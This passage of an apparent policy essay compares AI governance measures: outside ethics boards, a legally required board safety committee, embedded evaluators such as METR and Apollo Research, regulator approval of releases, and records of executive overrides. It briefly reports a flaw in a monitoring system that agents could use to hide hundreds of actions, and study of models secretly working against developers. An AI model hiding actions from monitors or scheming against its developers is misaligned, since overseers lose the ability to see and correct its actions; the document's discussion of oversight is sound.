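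A veto works better when overrides are recorded. Directors can't use the veto if they don't know about an objection, and a committee that can stop a model can also approve it against advice.

Schuett and colleagues consider a different version, in which a company signs a contract to obey an outside ethics board. The contract could let the company's directors override a decision if they reached the same voting majority as the ethics board. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to resist giving up this much control, and note that a company that disobeyed would at worst be liable under the contract. Members of a weaker panel can still resign in protest. In 2022, nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned after the company announced plans for drones with Tasers in schools without consulting them.

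### A board committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose changing state corporate law to require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety, made up of three independent directors who are all experts in the field. The committee would recommend rules for the company, require regular audits and set up a system for holding managers to the rules. Fan and Nguyen studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and concluded that the companies' unusual structures had not solved ordinary board problems, such as conflicts of interest. They admit that a committee would be expensive for startups but think the danger justifies the cost.

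The requirement for expertise is the most valuable part. Directors who understand the worked case's confidence interval would not accept "small sample" as a reason for an override. To meet the requirement, Anthropic's two-member committee, which has no AI researcher, would have to change considerably.

Other parts of the proposal are weaker. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could list candidates on its website. The association represents investors, who profit when a company grows quickly, so it is an odd place to look for independent safety directors. A company could also avoid one state's law by incorporating in another. The proposal doesn't give the committee a veto or require the committee to explain why it rejected advice, so the proposed committee needs an override record as much as an existing one does.

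### Embedded outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. CNBC reports that President Trump and most of the largest American technology companies also support the idea. These evaluators can find evidence that directors would otherwise receive only through executives, if at all.

An early trial at OpenAI shows how useful external review can be. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined the company's internal monitoring system in July and August 2026. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The public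 received only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had removed.

Anthropic has since given METR broader terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need its approval to publish.

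METR can't see legally privileged information at Anthropic. If executives put their reasons for an override in a request for legal advice, METR might never read them. Recording the reasons in an ordinary business file would avoid this.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information.

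Critics think the assessors' access is too narrow. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. That criticism seems fair, though the programme is still better than none.

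An override record would be particularly useful to these assessors. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a reviewer told Apollo that executives had ignored an objection, a signed record could provide independent evidence. But none of the four claims Apollo is testing concerns how executives treat internal advice, so OpenAI would have to add that subject to the agreement.

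Payment also affects independence, because an evaluator that might lose a larger contract has a reason to be lenient. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for evaluation work by Accenture, a consulting company with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

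### Approval by a regulator

Outside evaluators can criticise a release but can't stop it, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent team with that power inside each major developer, paid from a fund to which all participating developers contribute. The team could stop a large training run from starting, block the release of a model above a stated capability level, or prevent agents from operating outside a sandbox. Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with a contract, because companies could sign one without waiting for a legislature, and later replace it with a law. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* gives similar power to a board of technical experts, which would have to see a safety case before training could resume.

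American officials currently do more after an incident than before a release. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may successfully contest these allegations. Even a successful suit can't undo the attack, but Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed government testing before release, which would involve officials earlier.

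Requiring a regulator's approval would protect the public even when the directors, founders and investors all wanted to proceed. It would also be the most expensive of these measures. Officials would need specialists whom the companies can pay far more, and their reviews would delay useful models. Officials might also hesitate to use their power. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

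A regulator deciding on the biology model would still want to know what the company's reviewers had advised. With an override record, its officials could start from the 12 failures and the dispute about stolen passwords instead of having to discover both themselves.
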